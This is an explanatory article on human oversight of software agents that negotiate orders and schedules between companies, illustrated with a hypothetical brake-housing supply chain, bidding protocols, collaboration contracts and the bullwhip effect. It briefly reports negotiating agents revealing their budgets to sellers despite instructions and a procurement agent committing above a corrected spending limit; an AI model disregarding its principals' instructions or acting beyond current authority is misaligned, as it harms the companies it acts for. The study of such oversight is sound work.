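# Human oversight of autonomous production systems linked across companies

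## Factories, software agents and the links between companies

Human oversight of a production system is the ability of responsible people to see what the system does, understand it, and change or stop it in time. This is an old subject within a single factory, but oversight has become harder because companies now let software agents place orders, set schedules, negotiate prices and adjust production, and these agents deal with other companies' systems as well as their owner's. An agent is software that pursues a goal by repeatedly observing, deciding and acting. It may use fixed rules, a policy learned from data, or a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind chatbots. When one company's agent changes an order, a machine in another company's plant may start, stop or switch to a different part, and nobody at the first company has authority over that machine.

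### The layers of a plant

Most factory equipment is automatic but not autonomous. Xia (2026), in *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Stuttgart, distinguishes the two by the conditions they can handle. An automaton follows predefined logic in a closed, predictable setting, like a press that closes whenever a part reaches a sensor. An autonomous system works under partly unpredictable conditions, interprets its situation while it runs, and adjusts its behaviour to reach an objective. An autonomous production unit is therefore a machine, a line or a whole plant whose software chooses the next step toward a goal. For example, a casting line might reorder the day's jobs when a mould cracks. Such a unit is also a cyber-physical system, meaning that sensors and actuators connect the software to the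 machines, so its decisions have physical effects.

Engineers usually describe a plant as a stack of levels. The common reference is the ISA-95 standard, which the International Society of Automation (ISA) bases on the older Purdue model. *ISA-95*, a reference page from the OPC Foundation, an industrial communication standards body, gives the levels and their time scales, illustrated here with a foundry. Level 0 is the physical process, such as molten metal filling a mould. Level 1 is the sensors and actuators, such as a furnace thermometer and a valve. At level 2, controllers hold the temperature steady and respond in fractions of a second. Level 3 runs the plant's operations over seconds to days, including assigning moulds to lines for the shift, tracking quality laboratory results and scheduling pump maintenance. Level 4 is company planning, which covers orders, purchasing and logistics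 over days to months. The international version, IEC's *Enterprise-control system integration* (2013), assigns levels 1 to 3 to the operations and control domain and level 4 to the enterprise domain.

The numbering varies a little between documents. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), guidance that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote with eight other agencies, puts sensors at level 0 and controllers at level 1, and adds a level 5 for business networks. (Operational technology, or OT, is the hardware and software that monitor and control physical equipment.) According to the guidance, predictive models are typically used at levels 0 to 3, for example to detect a failing bearing or a drifting measurement, while LLMs are typically used at the business levels above. So the agents best able to negotiate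 with another company are usually furthest from the machines, though their decisions still affect the machines through the next day's schedule.

"Real time" also means a longer delay at level 4 than at level 3. At level 3, according to the OPC Foundation, it means a few seconds after something happens on the shop floor. At level 4 it can mean daily, or a few hours after the end of a shift. A customer's agent that reads a stock count from a supplier's planning system may therefore be acting on a figure from before the last breakdown.

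Other companies connect to this stack in two places. At level 4, orders, forecasts, delivery dates and invoices cross the company's boundary. The connections at lower levels are less visible. CISA notes that some OT devices now come with built-in AI that may need an internet connection, and that some plants run their supervisory control software in a cloud, which can add delay and new openings for attack. If a vendor discloses little, the plant's owner may not know that some functions connect to outside systems. The agencies advise operators to push data out of the plant network instead of giving outsiders standing access, to ask whether a product can work without the vendor's cloud, and to make sure they can turn its AI features on or off themselves.

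### Five companies and one brake housing

In a hypothetical supply chain, carmaker A buys brake housings that foundry B casts and company C machines to their final dimensions. Carrier D moves the housings from B to C and then to A. All four send data to E, a cloud service that proposes production slots and pick-up times. Each company runs its own agents.

| Company | What it knows | What it controls | What its agents decide |
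|---|---|---|---|
| A, carmaker | Car orders, its stock of housings, its assembly plan | Its assembly line and its purchases | How many housings to order, and for which day |
| B, foundry | Furnace condition, mould wear, scrap rate | Furnaces and casting lines | Casting sequence, metal purchases, delivery dates to offer |
| C, machining | Tool wear, measured dimensions of each housing | Machine tools and the release of finished parts | Which batch to machine next |
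| D, carrier | Truck positions, drivers' remaining hours, other customers' loads | Trucks and depots | Routes, pick-up times, the price of an extra run |
| E, scheduling service | The capacity and order data that the other four submit | Its own software and servers | Proposed slots for casting, machining and transport |

Some of the gaps in the second column are deliberate. B does not want to show A its scrap rate, because A's buyers would bring it up in the next price talks. E sees more of the chain than anyone else, but it sees only what its customers choose to send.

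Suppose that on a Tuesday evening A's ordering agent reads a high sales figure for one model and adds 400 housings to next week's order. E recalculates, and B's agent accepts the new slot and brings a mould change forward to the night shift. C's agent pushes back another customer's batch, and D's agent books a truck. Whatever negotiation procedure the agents use, each acceptance creates a commitment, which is an obligation to another company that arises from an agent's action. When A's planner arrives on Wednesday and finds that the sales figure was a data-entry error, the metal is already in the moulds. The planner cannot stop B's furnace, and B's shift leader, who can, had no reason to because the larger order looked good for the foundry.

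### What oversight consists of

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report that the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, defines oversight as keeping agents' activity visible so that the people operationally responsible can interpret it and intervene. On the Tuesday evening, B's shift leader had a complete record of the foundry's own actions and the power to halt them, but did not know why the order had grown and so could not interpret them. A's planner did understand what had happened, but twelve hours too late.

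How much time a person has to intervene depends on the level of control. A person has hours to object to a change in next week's casting plan, but no time to object when a controller corrects a furnace every few hundred milliseconds. Companies therefore use several forms of oversight side by side.

One form of oversight is approval of each action, where the agent proposes it and a person releases it. A's planner might sign off every order above the usual weekly quantity, which would have caught the 400 housings if the planner had thought to check the sales figure. CISA favours this form close to the machines and advises plant owners to limit AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop. Approval delays the work, and a reviewer who faces hundreds of requests a day soon stops reading them.

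Under supervision, the agent acts without waiting for approval while a person watches and can interrupt. Reid and colleagues list the powers this requires: stopping an agent, pausing a workflow, revoking access to tools, rolling back staged actions and forcing manual mode. They warn against arrangements in which people can approve actions but cannot meaningfully intervene. The supervisor must also notice problems, and the CISA guidance cautions that where AI directly influences control, a problem can escalate before operators become aware of it.

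The remaining form of oversight is to set limits beforehand. People at A fix a maximum order, a price range and a minimum notice period, and software checks every action against them. Limits work at any speed, so they are the only form available for the fastest decisions. But they cover only what somebody foresaw. For example, the combined actions of four agents can produce a bad week even if each agent stays within sensible limits.

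In practice companies mix the three. In *How using autonomous AI in supply chains can build economic resilience*, Gieger and Metzger (2026) recommend that firms decide before a disruption when agents may act alone, when they need approval and when they must escalate. A common rule, which Reid and colleagues also list as a control, is to let automated policy handle low-risk, reversible actions and to send irreversible or unusual ones to a person. The rule is harder to apply between companies, because company A can reverse an order in its own planning system with one click, but company B decides whether to take back 400 castings.

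### Three tiers of governance

Reid and colleagues sort systems of interacting agents by the minimum set of common rules that binds any two agents. Under singular governance, one organisation governs every agent and can change or halt any of them. In the example, all the agents inside foundry B form such a system. Under federated governance, several organisations run agents under an agreed framework and none controls the whole system. In open environments, no common authority exists, and an agent has to distrust an unknown counterpart unless it can verify the counterpart's claims. B's purchasing agent would be in an open environment if it searched the open internet for scrap metal from unknown sellers.

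The brake-housing chain belongs to the federated tier. In the report's terms, a federated framework has an agreement layer, which covers obligations, liability and dispute settlement, and an infrastructure layer, which covers the shared message formats, identities and monitoring that the agents rely on. Supply contracts among A, B, C and D provide most of the agreement layer, while E's terms of use and software provide much of the infrastructure layer. The report compares the arrangement to a flight from Sydney to Singapore, which involves two national regulators and two air traffic control systems but is routine because both countries follow a shared framework.

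The comparison makes supply chains look somewhat more cooperative than they are. Aviation authorities share an interest in the aircraft landing. A and B both want the housings to arrive, but they disagree about the price and about who pays when a line stands idle. Reid and colleagues count such mixed motives among the risk factors that appear at this tier. E's position is also awkward, because it sets some of the rules as the mediating party but, under the report's definitions, becomes another participant once it runs its own scheduling agents.

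The tiers were developed for LLM-based agents, with no claim that they hold for other kinds. Extending them to other agents seems safe when the question is who can stop what, because A has no more authority over a rule-based scheduler at B than over a language model there. The failures that the report attributes to how language models interpret instructions apply less well to other kinds of agents.

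### Where the idea came from

Engineers proposed factories of cooperating software units long before language models. *The MAS4AI framework for human-centered agile and smart manufacturing* (2023) traces the idea to holonic manufacturing, which dates from the early 1990s. A holon is an autonomous, cooperative building block of a factory. It has an information-processing part and often a physical one, and it can contain smaller holons and belong to a larger one. Proponents accepted that fully autonomous units would run into conflicts, so they kept some hierarchy to resolve them. Two designs shaped most later work. Van Brussel and colleagues published PROSA in 1998, and Leitão and Restivo followed in 2006 with ADACOR, which tried to balance plant-wide optimisation against quick local responses to disturbances. Industry 4.0, the programme for digitally connected production, later added a common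 vocabulary through the asset administration shell, a standard digital description of a machine, part or plant that other systems can query. The MAS4AI project uses these shells to let agents find one another and to describe workers' skills to the system. In 2023 its framework was still a prototype in industrial trials, with no final evaluation.

### How far deployment has gone

The brake-housing chain, with agents at all five companies, is ahead of documented practice. Reid and colleagues consulted companies for a snapshot of mid-2026 and found that deliberate coordination among several agents was rare. Organisations had many agents but were not combining them into systems, apart from coding tools that start helper agents for subtasks. The companies that Reid and colleagues name are online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and agent start-ups. None is a manufacturer, so the finding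 is only suggestive for factories. Similarly, Gieger and Metzger wrote in September 2026 that most supply chains still rely on people to carry decisions between disconnected systems. Metzger runs industry AI at SAP, which sells software to replace those handoffs, and so had little reason to understate how far automation had gone.

The systems now working between companies automate one side of the exchange. Pactum, a procurement software company, runs agents that negotiate with suppliers for the retailer Walmart within preset parameters. Reid and colleagues describe this system as in large-scale use, with people negotiating for the suppliers. HappyRobot's agents negotiate freight rates and make bookings by phone and email for operators including DHL, Ryder and Flexport, and the carriers who answer are also mostly human. *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026), from the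 trade publication PYMNTS, reported that agents were already closing deals while companies were still working out how much authority to give them.

Software trades with software in a few markets. The same Gradient Institute report cites Tesla's Autobidder, which bids for a large battery in South Australia, and advertising auctions that clear in milliseconds. Electricity and advertising slots are standard goods, and one market operator sets the rules for everyone. A brake housing is a custom part whose tolerances the companies have to agree on, so those markets are a poor guide to how soon B's agent will negotiate with A's.

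The newest industrial material on single plants is mostly announcements and prototypes. In November, NVIDIA (2026) presented a design for a "factory manager" agent that hands work to specialist agents for inspection, robot transport and finding the cause of defects, while the plant's developers define which decisions an operator must review. This kind of deliberate coordination was missing in mid-2026. But the design is available only through early access, and the company demonstrated the transport agent with a robot simulator. The closest example to a working site is a Siemens electronics factory in Erlangen, where agents run simulations to fit rush orders into the plan. NVIDIA expects such a system to make savings of "up to 20%" possible, but this is not a measured result. In *Agent-Based Systems for Industrial Applications*, the German research institute Fraunhofer IOSB offers manufacturers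 assistants that let workers question and operate machines in ordinary language. The institute calls the technology production-ready but names no factory that uses it. Xia built prototypes in which LLM agents planned tasks and issued machine commands with high accuracy, and concluded that safety-critical conditions still require human intervention.

Spending on supply chain agents is growing faster than the evidence about them. Gieger and Metzger quote a forecast by the research firm Gartner that spending on supply chain software with agent features will rise from under $2 billion in 2025 to $53 billion in 2030. In October, Pactum (2026) launched an agent for handling purchase requests and promised in a headline that it would shorten cycle times by 90%, which is the vendor's figure for its own product.

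Automation may shift from one-sided to two-sided without anyone announcing it. Reid and colleagues warn that a company can build an agent for human counterparts, assume that it governs the whole system, and be wrong from the day a supplier starts using its own agent to reply. Walmart's suppliers could do that at any time. Reid and colleagues also write that an organisation enters a tier by its own deployment decisions, which is in tension with this warning because here the supplier makes the decision, and the buyer may learn of it late.

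## How agents make, change and cancel agreements between companies

When the buyer and the supplier both use agents, the agents need a procedure for asking, offering and accepting, and both companies need to know when a deal exists. Most procedures in manufacturing research descend from the Contract Net Protocol, which R. G. Smith published in 1980. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) breaks the protocol into five steps. A manager agent announces a task, other agents bid for it, the manager awards it to the best bidder, the winner does the work, and the winner reports the result. No agent has to bid, and no central planner has to know everyone's capacity, which suits companies that keep their order books private.

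### A bidding round, step by step

The German engineering associations VDI and VDE adapted the Contract Net for industry in their guideline 2193, which sets out a message format and a bidding procedure. The messages use vocabulary from asset administration shells. Most of these shells are passive and only answer queries about a machine, part or plant. A proactive shell adds software that sends requests and makes offers, so it works as an agent. *Decentralized Multi-Stage Service Negotiation in Value Networks with Proactive AAS* (Dietrich, Ellwein and colleagues, 2026) describes proactive shells built at the University of Stuttgart and shows what happens inside each step of the bidding procedure.

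Suppose A's agent puts the 400 extra housings out to bid instead of taking the slot that scheduling service E proposes. The agent first finds foundries to ask, a step called discovery. It can write to suppliers it already knows, broadcast the request to everyone, or publish it under the name of a service, such as casting, so that only companies offering that service receive it.

The call for proposals then states the quantity, quality and delivery date. The Stuttgart design divides the data in each shell into public properties, which go into messages, and private properties, which the company keeps internal and uses only for checking. A can keep its maximum price private, and B its production cost.

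B's agent checks whether the foundry can make the part and has free capacity. If the furnaces are full, the agent refuses. Otherwise it reserves the capacity and sends an offer. Offers are binding under the guideline, so B cannot promise the same furnace hours to another customer until A answers or the response time runs out.

A's agent collects offers until its deadline, discards any that are late or malformed, tests the rest against its private limits, and picks the passing offer with the lowest weighted cost. It sends an order to the winner and rejections to the other bidders, who release their reservations. If the order arrives in time, B's agent confirms it, then reports the result when the castings are finished. If no offer passes A's tests, A's agent can wait and call for offers again.

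The companies also have to settle who may read which data. A data space, such as Catena-X in the car industry, is an arrangement for exchanging data between companies in which each owner sets the terms of use. Data-space protocols include a negotiation about access to data and the purposes for which the recipient may use it. This negotiation is separate from the one about parts, so B can let A read its delivery forecasts without agreeing to deliver anything.

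Companies can often negotiate while sharing very little data. In *Collaboration Contracts for Cross-Organizational Industrial Agents*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) simulated 200 procurement cases at the Harbin Institute of Technology. When suppliers disclosed exact figures, every case ended correctly, either in a delivery or in a justified refusal to commit. The results were equally good when suppliers answered only the relevant question, such as whether they could commit to at least 90 units. By the researchers' scoring, exact figures revealed four times as much information as these answers. When suppliers gave ranges, 93% of cases ended correctly, because some ranges straddled the buyer's limit. The simulation assumed that suppliers answered truthfully, but a real supplier that wants the order may overstate its capacity.

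### Many bidders and several stages

A bidding round with a handful of companies takes seconds. In *Analysis of Asset Administration Shell-based Negotiation Processes for Scaling Applications*, Dietrich, Lechler and Verl (2026) tested bidding with hundreds of companies. They started with one provider and two requesters and repeatedly doubled the network until it had 256 providers and 512 requesters, with ten runs at each size. Each requester requested one of five services, and each party waited five seconds for replies.

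Their measure of scalability compares the time that the network needs to settle all requests at two sizes. Because there were always two requesters per provider, it reduces to

Ψ = Δt(k₁) / Δt(k₂),

where Δt(k₁) is the time at the baseline size and Δt(k₂) the time at the larger size. A value of 1 would mean that growth costs no time. The baseline took 21.7 seconds on average and the longest runs took up to 360 seconds, so Ψ fell to about 0.06 at worst. The researchers estimated that the work and the response times alone should have needed about 30 seconds. That looks low, since each provider had on average two jobs of about 20 seconds, but even 50 seconds is far below 360.

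Part of the delay came from the bidding rules. A provider with an open offer could not answer other calls, and every requester chose the cheapest offer, so queues formed. With 128 providers, requesters had to call about four times on average before they succeeded. Message traffic per participant also grew steeply. Some of the delay was an artefact of starting all 512 requesters on one computer, which took up to 90 seconds, but the researchers judged that the trend was still clear.

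The later Stuttgart study tested different ways for providers to answer requests. Four simulated companies (a warehouse, a milling shop, an engraver and an assembler) supplied the stages of a small multi-tool. Agents negotiated five product orders, including one that no provider could make and one that no offer could satisfy. When providers answered requests in order of arrival, the five orders took 547.8 seconds. When they collected requests for a few seconds and served those that best fitted their quality level, the orders took 487.7 seconds, or 11% less. Passing all messages through an intermediary made no real difference (548.0 seconds). Dietrich and colleagues replaced the machines with timers and ran everything on one computer, so neither study shows how the procedure performs between real companies. They also assumed that all companies use terms in the same way and mostly left contract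 variants out of the model.

The multi-stage design matters for oversight because the requesting agent negotiates each stage only after the earlier stages are complete. In the brake-housing chain, A's agent would buy castings from B, wait for B to make them, and only then ask C for a machining slot. If C is full, A owns 400 castings that nobody will machine that week. The Stuttgart agent would repeat its call up to 30 times and then record the request as unachievable. A could avoid this risk by negotiating all the stages before ordering any of them, but then B would have to hold furnace time while C and D decide.

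### When a message becomes a commitment

A protocol that lists only the permitted messages and their order doesn't specify what the messages mean. Chopra and Singh (2011), in *Agent Communication*, give the example of a seller who raises the price after making an offer. The message log shows only a second offer, but the seller has cancelled one commitment and created another. The word "quote" can also mean different things, since a price quote usually commits the seller to that price, while a stock quote only reports the last trade. If the buyer treats an offer as binding and the seller does not, their dealings can break down even though every message came in the right order.

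Many protocols work without stated meanings, as Chopra and Singh acknowledge, because the programmers on both sides agreed on the meanings beforehand. Programmers are less likely to have done so when a supplier's agent answers a buyer it has never dealt with.

Researchers write a commitment as C(debtor, creditor, antecedent, consequent), which means that the debtor owes the creditor the consequent once the antecedent is true. When A orders the castings, the companies create at least two commitments. B owes A 400 castings by the agreed date, and A owes B payment once it has inspected and accepted them. A's commitment exists from the moment of the deal, although no money is due for days or weeks.

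Agents that negotiate in ordinary language add a difficulty, because someone has to work out the agreed terms from their messages. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), buyer and seller agents exchanged free text alongside formal offers, and software extracted the final terms from most of the deals. The researchers checked this by having a second model, from a different family, repeat the extraction in 300 of the experiments. Two companies in a dispute would have no neutral researcher to run such a check.

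One remedy is to use a language model for the discussion and fixed rules to control what takes effect. *Multi-Agent Scheduling with LLM-Assisted Contract Net Negotiation for Stream Processing* (2026) describes agents that move data streams between servers. They negotiate in natural language, but each message carries a label such as call, proposal or refusal, and the rules check the model's interpretation before anyone acts on it. Wang and colleagues tested such checks in 300 simulated contract negotiations, 69 of which had no workable solution. Without checks, the software accepted a contract in 9 of those 69, and with checks it accepted none. The overall share of correct outcomes stayed at 65%, because the checks rejected bad drafts without producing better ones. Several rounds of negotiation raised it to 79%.

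### Acting on authority that has changed

An agent can follow the procedure exactly and still make a deal that its company did not want. Reid and colleagues describe a company that sends a procurement agent to buy server hardware and authorises it to spend up to $20,000. Maintenance problems stretch the negotiation over several days, during which the responsible manager realises that the limit should have been $10,000 and corrects it in the company's access management system. But the agent read its limit only at the start, so it closes a deal above $10,000. The seller, which cannot see the correction, starts to act on the order, and the buyer's only recourse is the marketplace's dispute process.

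The agent in this example respected a limit, but the limit was out of date. Tests of whether language models stay within budget do not cover this failure. *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) found that no buyer agent overspent when its budget was at or above the retail price. In the harder cases, the budget was below the seller's cost, so the right choice was to walk away. Many agents also revealed their budget to the seller, although they were instructed not to unless strictly necessary. The models tested are from mid-2025, so the results are weak evidence about current ones. A better model would not fix the outdated limit anyway, because the agent cannot learn from the negotiation that the limit has changed.

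The direct fix is to check authority again at the moment of commitment. The check should run in ordinary software, as *Parallelism or Concession?* (2026) recommends for price caps, and the system should separate tentative actions from binding ones. That paper studies agents that negotiate with many sellers in parallel and warns of accidental commitments. In such negotiations, the software has to count all open offers and orders against one total. If the only limit were $10,000 per deal, A's agent could close a $9,000 deal with each of three foundries, committing A to $27,000 without breaking the rule.

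### Collaboration contracts

The proposal by Wang and colleagues covers the whole life of an agreement. It uses a collaboration contract, which is a shared software record of a business relationship. The record holds numbered versions of the agreement that nobody can overwrite, a ledger of commitments, and references to evidence such as delivery and inspection records. Agents can propose changes to the record, but only the companies can consent to them.

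To form an agreement, the agents invite partners, exchange proposals and assemble a draft. Software then computes a hash of the draft, a short code that changes if anyone alters a single term. Each company confirms that code through its own system and states its role and how long the confirmation is valid. If an agent later changes the delivery date, the earlier confirmations no longer count. Silence, an expired deadline or an agent writing "accept" in conversation does not count as consent. The software works out whose confirmation the draft needs, so an agent cannot leave anyone out. It also checks that each company's authority still holds when the agreement takes effect, a check the hardware buyer lacked.

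Each company decides how it confirms a deal. A director may read the terms, or a rule may approve everything below a certain value. A valid confirmation therefore does not mean that a person looked at the deal.

In the researchers' main example, a buyer wants 100 units and will accept as few as 80. A supplier commits to provide 90 units at a price of 10 each, a logistics company commits to carry them, and the buyer commits to pay after acceptance. Then a road closes and the delivery date is at risk. If the logistics company can take another road and still arrive on time, the agreement doesn't need to change. If it can't, its agent proposes an amendment, either a later date or faster transport for an extra fee.

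At this point the buyer owes the supplier 900, but nothing is due because the goods have not arrived. An agent that rewrites the schedule can easily forget the payment, since no invoice is overdue. The supplier might then deliver under a new version that does not mention being paid. To prevent this, the software ignores the proposal's own list of affected obligations and reads every outstanding commitment from the ledger. The amendment has to deal with each one in one of five ways:

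- carry it into the new version unchanged
- discharge it because the debtor has performed it
- excuse it under an agreed exception
- record it as breached
- waive it with the consent of the company to which it is owed

If the amendment omits the payment, the software rejects all of it. If the quantity and price are unchanged, the companies can carry the payment forward. If the supplier now delivers only 80 units, the amount changes, so they must end the old payment obligation on stated grounds and create a new one. The old version of the agreement stays in force until every affected company has confirmed the exact amendment, so a carrier still waiting for the buyer's answer is late under the old date. Once the goods arrive and pass inspection, the payment falls due, and the supplier can trace its invoice to a specific commitment in a specific version of the agreement.

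### How well the amendment check worked

Wang and colleagues tested the scheme by removing parts of it. Agents running on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open-weight language model, handled simulated business cases in up to 37 rounds. There were five tests with 100 cases each, and the agents handled every case twice, once with the full system and once with a safeguard removed, which makes 1,000 runs. Half the cases were straightforward and half contained a trap aimed at the missing safeguard. The results for the cases with traps were:

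| Safeguard removed | Correct with full system | Correct without the safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the list of obligations from the ledger | 37 of 50 | 16 of 50 |
| Keeping obligations on the list before they fall due | 1 of 50 | 10 of 50 |
| Replacing old obligations with new ones in a single step | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| Requiring all affected companies to sign before closing | 31 of 50 | 37 of 50 |
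| Several safeguards at once | 30 of 50 | 41 of 50 |

The first row shows the study's main result. The agents were correct 74% of the time with the check and 32% without it, a difference that is very unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.00025). On the straightforward cases, they got 30 of 50 right both with and without the check. Blocking bad amendments at the end explains only part of the gap. In 24 cases the agents succeeded only with the check, and in 17 of those the unchecked run had already gone wrong earlier, by looping or stopping too soon, so the check's feedback seems to have helped the agents before the final step. In a small follow-up, the agents solved 9 of 10 trap cases both with and without the check, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

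The full system did worse in the second row, which covers obligations that exist but are not yet due, like the payment in the road-closure example. The researchers could not explain why. Their records were not detailed enough to determine whether the safeguard had blocked legitimate progress or whether removing it had let the agents take unsafe shortcuts. In a later audit of 20 new cases, all 40 runs failed. The agents first asked the buyer to confirm a new freight charge, but most of the drafts required confirmation from the logistics company, and the simulator did not let the agents replace a wrong confirmation. This explains the failures in the audit but not why the full system did worse in the original test. The differences in the last two rows could be due to chance.

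Getting everyone's consent was also a problem in a separate experiment. The researchers tested two versions of the system on 477 cases. The versions produced correct outcomes in 53 and 54 cases, about 11% each. Agreements took effect in 19 cases with one version and 77 with the other. Missing confirmations were the most common reason for rejection in both. The agents had only 20 decisions per case, and the researchers name the model's ability as one possible cause, so a stronger model might do better.

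In the three-company trial, agents for a buyer, a supplier and a logistics company, running on a related Qwen model, agreed on an order, amended it after a road closure and a loss of capacity, delivered 75 units, paid the supplier 47,000 yuan and the carrier 1,500 yuan, and closed the contract. An independent program ran 68 checks, and all of them passed. The trial shows that the process can work but not how often, because it was a single simulated run on a known case and the developers stopped adjusting the system once they had seen a success.

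In the run, the buyer had asked for 100 units, with 47,000 yuan as the starting point for negotiation, but its agent agreed to pay the same sum for 75, a third more per unit. The first agreement took effect one time step before its delivery deadline, although transport took two steps. The software had checked only that the deadline was in the future. Every company had properly consented to a deadline that the carrier could not meet, a problem that a person who knew the route would probably have noticed. The buyer later waived the delay.

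### Approvals, confirmations and cooling-off periods

*Agent-Native Applications* (2026) gives an example of an approval threshold in purchasing. A supplier proposes an exclusive multi-year contract, which is more than the buyer's agent may agree to alone. The system stops the agent and shows the procurement director the terms, the evidence about the supplier and the rule that triggered the review. The director can approve, reject or change the deal. Ordinary reorders continue without review. The company can lower the threshold later, for example if an agent keeps accepting thin margins from newly found suppliers.

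Human approval fits badly with fast bidding. In the Stuttgart experiments, agents waited five or ten seconds for an answer, which is too short for a director to review a contract. If B keeps an offer open for four hours so that someone at A can approve it, B cannot sell that furnace time to anyone else in the meantime. With several customers reviewing offers at once, much of the foundry's capacity could be reserved for deals that never happen. B might respond by charging for long reservations or making non-binding offers.

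Reid and colleagues recommend that both agents also send a structured statement of the terms before a deal becomes final. Software can compare the two statements almost instantly and catch differences in how the companies understood the deal. The statements also give a supervisor a short summary to read. This check would not have caught the mistaken order for 400 housings, because A's and B's agents would both have stated 400.

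Reid and colleagues propose a cooling-off period, a delay before a transaction clears during which a person can still intervene. If A's agent orders on Tuesday evening and the order becomes final at ten on Wednesday morning, A's planner has time to find the data-entry error and withdraw the order. But B loses the night shift, because it cannot change the mould until the order is final, and a correct urgent order would wait just as long as a mistaken one. B could start early at its own risk, but it would then bear the loss if A withdrew.

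Companies can save time by agreeing on some changes in advance. Wang and colleagues describe a clause that allows a two-day extension after a confirmed transport disruption. When a road closes, software checks that the condition is met and applies the clause without a new negotiation. People have already made the decision without time pressure, but the clause covers only disruptions they foresaw.

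### Cancelling work that has started

Work in a foundry is hard to cancel, even though an agent can easily send a cancellation message. The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA, 2002) included a cancel message in its standards for agent communication. An agent sends it to stop an interaction, and the two sides are supposed to end the interaction in a way that both accept. The other agent can reply that the cancellation failed. The real-world effects of cancelling actions are "explicitly not addressed" in the standard.

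Suppose A's planner cancels the 400 housings on Wednesday morning. Before the mould change, B would have lost only a reservation. After the change, B loses the labour and furnace time and has to change the mould back. Once the metal is in the moulds, B can melt the castings down, but it cannot recover the energy or the night shift's work. Any housings C has already machined fit only A's brakes. C has also delayed another customer's batch to make room, and cancelling A's order does not recover that customer's lost time. A cooling-off period that ends after B has started work does little to reduce these costs, and Reid and colleagues note that cancellation windows and dispute procedures work only at human speed.

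Companies can also incur costs without reaching an agreement. While agents negotiate, a supplier may hold capacity or order an inspection. If the talks fail, a temporary hold can simply expire, but the inspector still expects payment. In Wang and colleagues' scheme, the company that starts such preparations records their cost, expiry date and release conditions. If it needs a partner's commitment before preparing, it has to make a separate agreement.

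A also has to find every agreement that depended on the cancelled order, including those with C and D. Wang and colleagues used 500 random changes to test software that traces such dependencies. It missed no affected agreement, but 61% of the items it flagged were unaffected, and it saved only 28% of the work of checking everything. The software also started with a complete map of the dependencies, which no company in the brake-housing chain has, since C does not tell A which customer's batch it moved.

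A and B can still agree beforehand who pays at each stage. Their contract could let A cancel for free until B changes the mould, then require A to pay for the mould change, and also for metal and energy once pouring begins. A's agent would then need to know which stage B has reached, and B's agent would have to warn A before the cost of cancelling goes up.

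## How ordering errors grow along a supply chain

The mistaken order for 400 housings reached B at its original size. In a longer chain an error often grows, because each company treats the orders it receives as a sign of demand and changes its own purchases by more than those orders changed. This growth in the variability of orders from the customer's end of the chain to the producer's is called the bullwhip effect. Lee, Padmanabhan and Whang (1997), in *The Bullwhip Effect in Supply Chains*, trace the name to Procter & Gamble. Babies used the company's nappies at a steady rate and shop sales varied only moderately, but distributors' orders varied much more, and the company's own orders for materials varied even more.

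In the 1950s, Jay Forrester, a computer engineer at MIT, had already identified companies' own ordering policies as a cause. According to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Jay Forrester’s Shock to the System*, he traced violent fluctuations at a factory back to the original orders from retail stores and modeled the companies' ordering policies on a computer. The policies made production unstable even when consumers bought the same amount every week. Forrester (1958), in *Industrial Dynamics*, later argued that a company's success depends on how its flows of information, materials, money, people and equipment interact.

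The effect is common but not universal. *Information Transmission and the Bullwhip Effect* (2012) reports that purchases from suppliers varied more than sales to customers at about two thirds of the 4,689 public US companies it covers from 1974 to 2008.

### Why orders swing more than sales

The underlying cause is delivery delay. If castings arrived as soon as C ordered them, C could just replace what it used. But they take weeks to arrive, so C has to forecast demand when it orders.

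Suppose the companies buy in sequence: A orders finished housings from C, C orders castings from B, and B orders metal. Each follows the same sensible rule. It keeps two weeks of forecast demand in stock or on order, and forecasts by averaging the last five weeks. Normal demand is 100 housings a week. One week A uses 110, then demand returns to normal. In the busy week, A's average rises to 102, which raises its target from 200 to 204. It orders 114 housings, 110 to replace what it used and 4 to reach the new target. C receives the order for 114 and orders about 120 castings. B then orders metal for about 127. So 10 extra housings at the carmaker lead to an order for about 27 extra housings' worth of metal. Five weeks later, the busy week drops out of A's average. A orders only 96 housings, and B's metal order falls to about 76.

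Lee and colleagues identify four causes, including forecasting and batching. Companies combine their needs into weekly or monthly orders, so the supplier sees a spike followed by nothing. They batch because each order costs money to process (Procter & Gamble put each invoice at $35 to $75) and because full trucks are cheaper per item. Software agents could make processing almost free, but a carrier like D would still charge less per housing for a full truck.

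Price changes also distort orders, since buyers stock up during a discount and then stop buying. Shortages distort them too. When Hewlett-Packard rationed its LaserJet III printer, orders surged, and its managers could not tell real demand from resellers' attempts to get a bigger share. Many resellers cancelled when rationing ended, which cost the company millions of dollars in excess stock and unneeded capacity. During memory-chip shortages in the 1980s, customers placed the same order with several suppliers, bought from the first that could deliver and cancelled the rest. An agent that negotiates with many sellers in parallel could do the same at little expense to its owner.

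Lee and colleagues stress that all four causes affect even perfectly rational managers. They conclude that companies should change the chain's information, delays and pricing rather than the people who place the orders. Experiments with people complicate this conclusion. In the standard experiment, the Beer Game, four players run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Each week every player decides only how much to order from the next company up the chain. The players can't talk, only the retailer sees customer demand, and deliveries arrive after a delay. Sterman (1987), in *Modeling Managerial Behavior*, found that players do not fully count the supply line, the goods they have ordered but not yet received. They see empty shelves and order more, then order again the next week because nothing has arrived and the shelves are still empty.

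Croson and Donohue (2006), in *Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect*, removed the four rational causes by telling every player the distribution of customer demand and excluding batching, rationing and price changes. The bullwhip effect remained, so part of it comes from the structure of the chain and part from the people in it. Replacing the planners at A, B and C with agents could remove only the part that comes from people, and only if the agents are better than people at accounting for orders they have placed but not yet received.

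### A formula for the growth

Chen, Drezner and colleagues (2000), in *Quantifying the Bullwhip Effect in a Simple Supply Chain*, worked out how much forecasting and delay contribute on their own. For one company that orders from one supplier,

Var(orders) / Var(demand) ≥ 1 + 2L/p + 2L²/p²

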